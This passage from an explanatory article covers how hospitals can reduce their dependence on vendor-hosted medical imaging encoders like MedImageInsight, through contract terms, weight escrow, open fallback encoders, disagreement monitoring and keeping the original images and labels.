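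Sharing a model also makes its faults easier to detect, if hospitals cooperate. One hospital sees too few of these cancers to notice the drop in sensitivity, but the 100 hospitals together see about 1,670 a month, enough to measure sensitivity to within about 2 percentage points. They could spot the fault within weeks of learning which patients had cancer, and a single correction from the vendor would help them all.

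Open weights reduce only part of this risk. Microsoft says the open MedImageInsight became the most-used health and life sciences model in its catalogue, so any blind spot in it is already widespread. But each hospital's copy of the weights stays the same until the hospital replaces it, so a bad release can't reach everyone at once. Outsiders can also look for blind spots and publish what they find. A vendor can get some of the same benefit by releasing updates gradually, and Microsoft rolls out its automatic upgrades region by region.

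### Contracts and escrow

A hospital should ask the vendor for at least 12 months' notice before retiring a model, a fixed version until then, and a period in which the old and new encoders both run. It should also ask for a limit on price rises, and all these commitments should bind any company that buys the vendor. The GDELT Project recommends a legally binding end date for each model, based on how much the customer would have to spend to embed its archive again.

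Small customers may not get any of this, since Microsoft rules out extensions to its standard dates. A device maker with thousands of hospitals as customers has more bargaining power, mostly before it signs. Even then, a contract depends on the vendor's ability to honor it. If the vendor goes bankrupt, compensation won't restore the tool, and a promise of advance notice doesn't prevent an outage.

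In an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits the weights and preprocessing software with a neutral company, which releases them to customers if the vendor closes the service. Storage is not an obstacle, since the 612 million parameters in MedImageInsight's two encoders take up about 1.2 GB at 16-bit precision.

The obstacle to escrow is getting the vendor to agree. Microsoft advertises that nobody can copy the Premium models' weights out of Azure, and its sales page doesn't offer escrow. The terms of some training datasets would also forbid a release. If a model is continuously retrained, the vendor would have to deposit every version that customers use. Someone would also have to run each deposit on test images, because a missing preprocessing file could make it useless. Escrow is worth requesting for a device that will be on sale for years, but a research group would do better to choose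 an open encoder from the start.

### A local fallback and a second encoder

A hospital can prepare for outages and model retirement by keeping an open encoder ready on another machine. It would train heads for that encoder on the same labels, set separate thresholds and test the result as carefully as the main tool. A Premium customer could use the open MedImageInsight. Google's MedSigLIP is another choice, and Google Cloud publishes a container for it that reads DICOM files. In the Wisconsin comparison, MedSigLIP's mean AUC with frozen encoders was only about two points below the open MedImageInsight's.

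The fallback has to be somewhere the same failure won't reach, because a copy in the same Azure region could go down with the endpoint. The hospital should also practise the switch. Starting a T4 machine for an hour every week, sending it the day's X-rays and comparing the alerts would cost about $73 a year in computing. If the product is regulated, its maker also needs authorisation for the fallback encoder before using it on patients.

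Running two encoders all the time protects against more, but it increases false alarms. If each tool misses 10% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent, flagging a patient when either tool does so cuts the misses to 1%. It also raises the false-positive rate to 36%:

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

Most radiology departments would find that hard to accept, and with correlated errors the hospital would gain less in return.

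The second encoder is more useful as a monitor. The hospital acts only on the main tool's alerts but counts how often the two tools disagree. If disagreements jump from 5% to 15% overnight, one of the encoders or its preprocessing has probably changed. A change in the scanners may make both tools worse without making them disagree more, so the hospital still needs to test both tools on labelled images.

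A hospital can use its test set to check how often the two encoders make the same errors. If each tool misses 14 of 139 cancers and their errors are independent, they should have about 1.4 missed cancers in common, on average. If they have eight in common, the second encoder doesn't give much protection against the first one's errors. The open MedImageInsight has the same architecture as Premium, so it may well share many of Premium's faults, though it would be a good fallback during outages.

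### Keeping the images and labels

The hospital's cheapest safeguard is to store what it would need to switch to a new encoder: the original DICOM files, the labels, the list of patients in each training and test set, and the old heads' scores and thresholds. Saved embeddings alone aren't enough, because a new encoder has to start from the images.

Stored images and labels help with any switch, whether the vendor retires the model, raises the price or changes owner. In the example with five heads, they save the hospital about $9,000 to $46,000 in labelling. At 10 MB per X-ray, the 13,900 test images would take up 139 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop, though patient data belongs on a secure server. The hospital should include the right to keep and reuse these data in its initial agreements, particularly if an outside company does the labelling or stores the results.
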